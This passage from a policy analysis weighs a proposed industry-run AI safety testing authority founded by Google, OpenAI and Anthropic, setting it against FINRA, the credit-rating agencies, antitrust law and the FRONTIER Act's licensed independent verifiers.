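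Appeals would become more important if the tests became compulsory. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the broker was likely to show that a private body could not lawfully use that power without government supervision. A private authority that could keep a model off the American market would probably face the same objection. The compulsory stage that Hassabis proposes for later therefore needs the federal oversight that the current plan omits.

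FINRA's record also shows that these safeguards may not be enough. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the brokers who fund it over small investors, and its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, considers its fines too low. Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, while SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG has an interest in finding misconduct because it advises lawyers in securities disputes, but it is still striking that FINRA labelled none.

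### Expertise, speed and the risk of self-grading

The companies' best argument is that they have the people and computers needed to test frontier models. The government's AI testing centre, part of NIST, has struggled to keep its leaders. Its director resigned in July after about three months. The administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. Industry insiders also told reporters that the centre lacked the money and technical expertise to examine the most complex systems. A private authority could pay staff more, and a new administration could not redirect it as easily as it could redirect the NIST consortium.

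The authority might also work faster than ISO and IEC. A frontier model may be out of date before those bodies finish voting on a test for it, whereas three companies that agree on a method could start using it within weeks. But they would save much of that time by leaving out the people who might object.

Those people could miss a safety limit that favours the founders. Suppose the three founders' chatbots give harmful answers to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 per cent of test prompts, and a new competitor's chatbot does so for 1.2 per cent. If the authority set the limit at 0.5 per cent, it would fail two of the three companies that pay for it. At 1 per cent, it would pass all three and fail only the competitor. An honest expert could defend either limit, so the authority could choose the one that suited its founders without anyone cheating.

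Nguyen and colleagues compare this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They warn that even a board with a public majority can suffer "composition drift", in which its public members gradually develop conflicts of interest. They would therefore divide the work. Money from outside the industry would pay for defining "safe", AI companies would fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations.

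In the example, someone without a financial stake would then choose between 0.5 and 1 per cent. This addresses the most important conflict of interest more directly than adding independent directors to an industry-funded board. It is harder to finance, though, and Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would provide the neutral funding. A government grant would bring back some of the political control that the companies have decided to do without.

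The authority would also have to keep some results confidential, so outsiders could not check every decision to pass a model. Its tests might reveal that a model can help design a weapon, and the government might classify that finding. Spies would have a strong incentive to target an organisation with early access to every frontier model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing unclassified ratings, giving the detailed findings to the developer and reserving the most dangerous details for people with security clearance.

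#### Whether the authority would replace law

Critics also fear that a private authority would give Congress an excuse not to legislate. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the EU code of practice, told Kahn's publication that he understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise roadmap to compulsory rules. Senator Bernie Sanders called for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (July 2026) recommended that the G7 governments accept an earlier offer from AI executives if governments and civil society joined the process and someone could enforce the results.

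The founders have not presented the authority as a substitute for law. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, and Amodei wants a regulator with the power to block models. These public positions make it less likely that the plan is simply a way to avoid regulation. But once a private authority existed, legislators who opposed regulation could cite it as a reason not to regulate, whatever its founders wanted. Trump used the White House accord in a similar way when he cited the companies' "self-policing" on the day he signed it.

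The authority could also make regulation easier by developing tests that Congress later adopts, much as US states adopted ASME's boiler code. But legislators might adopt the founders' choices along with their technical work, and a 1 per cent limit that began as a compromise among three companies could become the legal definition of a safe chatbot.

### Meta's refusal and the smaller developers

Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House accord, but it opposes the authority. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, advised Trump against the idea. In public, he argued that each company should be responsible for its own safety. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) describes this as a break with the other companies' calls for a joint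 slowdown.

In CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*, Zuckerberg predicts that companies which neglect safety will lose customers and face large claims if their models cause harm. He says Meta delayed its Muse agent to strengthen its security without waiting for others to do the same. The delay shows that a company can act alone, but other companies may not do so.

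Liability has a weakness too, because it usually takes effect after the damage is done. A few weeks earlier, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, without admitting wrongdoing. The size of the settlement supports Zuckerberg's point that lawsuits are expensive. But if the states were right, the threat of lawsuits had failed to protect the children.

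The accord suits Meta better than the authority would. Zuckerberg reportedly drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The accord puts an auditor and a board committee inside each company and gives no outside body power over a release. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The five largest American AI companies outside Anthropic and OpenAI are thus divided among several voluntary schemes, and a company can choose the one least demanding for it.

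Smaller developers have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Consistent with that position, Cohere later joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and others in a November international declaration committing them to common technical standards, while Google and Meta stayed out, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

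Hassabis tried to limit the burden on small firms by exempting models below the frontier threshold. The exemption helps a start-up with a modest product but does less for one that is about to catch up with the leaders, because the tests would begin to apply just as it became a serious competitor. Its established rivals would already know the process and have influenced the tests.

Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have further reasons for concern. Hassabis wanted developers to fix critical weaknesses that people discover after release. Google can do this for a model that runs on its own servers, but the developer of an open model cannot repair every copy that users have downloaded. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, so testing them does little to predict how the model will behave later. A fair test might have to examine the model without its safeguards,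 and an open model would then probably fail more often than a closed model with the same abilities.

A stricter test for open models could be justified, since Hassabis expects them to have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their AI income from closed models and would gain if open models failed the test. Hassabis's proposal reserved board seats for open-source representatives, who could at least challenge such a rule. Reports on the planned authority do not mention any such seats.

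The authority would also have trouble covering foreign models. Kahn pointed out that a compulsory American test would apply to any foreign company that wanted American customers, and other countries might come to rely on the results, as many rely on US drug approvals. A voluntary authority would give a Chinese developer such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 rivals the leading American models, much less reason to take part. Neither a compulsory test nor a voluntary authority would cover a model that a government built for its own military.

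### Antitrust exposure

The plan's legality under competition law depends on what the companies agree to do. As with other standards, publishing a test carries less legal risk than jointly enforcing it. If cloud companies or business customers refused to deal with any company that failed the test, the competitor at 1.2 per cent could claim, as Hydrolevel did, that a standards body had shut it out of the market.

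A coordinated slowdown would carry the most antitrust risk. Courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal per se, and in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for an agreement among engineers not to bid against one another. The AI companies could argue that slowing research is different from limiting sales, but slower research would also delay the products they sell. Amodei evidently saw the problem, because he asked for antitrust permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace.

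Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, though he did not name Anthropic. His suspicion is reasonable, since an exemption that lets companies slow down for safety could also let them avoid expensive competition. Limiting the exemption to specified safety measures, setting an end date and publishing what the companies agreed to could reduce that risk.

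Giving up federal oversight makes this antitrust problem worse. Courts have sometimes held that conduct the SEC closely supervises is exempt from antitrust law, so a body that reported to the SEC might have had some protection if Congress had given the agency the necessary powers. The private authority has to rely on the 2004 statute, which would cover it only if its procedures were open and balanced. Even then, the statute would not protect Google, OpenAI or Anthropic as participants. The founders therefore have a self-interested reason to admit their critics, since doing so would help the authority qualify.

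### Independent verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would put private experts under government control in another way. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the Republican Scott Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan among the bill's five original cosponsors. The bill would create a market of independent verification organisations, which are private assessors licensed by the Commerce Department, instead of one industry body.

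The duties increase with a developer's size. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentator's newsletter Amuse on X, large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and undergo an annual audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier. These are companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

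The auditor would check whether a company had followed its own plan, while the verifier would decide whether the plan kept risk acceptably low. Suppose a company's plan allows its chatbot to give useful help with 5 per cent of requests about biological weapons, and the actual rate is 4 per cent. The auditor would find that the company had followed its plan, but the verifier could conclude that a 5 per cent limit was far too high. None of the other American bodies that write AI standards has the verifier's task by law.

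| | Planned authority | Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Private organisations with a Commerce Department licence |
| Number of assessors | One body, perhaps with certified auditors | Several competing organisations |
| Duty to take part | None in law | Compulsory for very large developers |
| Outside check | None disclosed | Commerce can revoke a licence; a congressional watchdog reviews the market every year |

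Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. Competition could also lower standards. Developers would choose and presumably pay their verifiers, so a strict verifier might lose clients to a lenient one, as could happen with credit ratings. The power to revoke licences is meant to prevent this, but Commerce would have to notice poor work before it led to a disaster. Fathom itself wants the government to have more tools for closing gaps early, since the bill reserves emergency restrictions for imminent catastrophes.

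Amuse on X has the opposite worry, that too few organisations will qualify and developers will wait months for an assessment. The bill's sponsors anticipated this and ordered annual reviews of the market's capacity and independence. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative, doubts that private audits are enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

OpenAI supports the bill's independent assessments but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support fits with the planned authority, which could offer verifiers a ready-made set of tests because the bill does not prescribe a testing method. The founders could then influence the legal assessment of their own models without holding a licence. Commerce could limit that influence by asking verifiers to justify their tests.

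The bill would also override some state laws. Trahan's office has said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. A weak system of verifiers could therefore leave residents of those states with less protection than they have now.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 17 September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. He thought it could become part of a larger package ready for a vote in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, perhaps after the companies' authority has opened.
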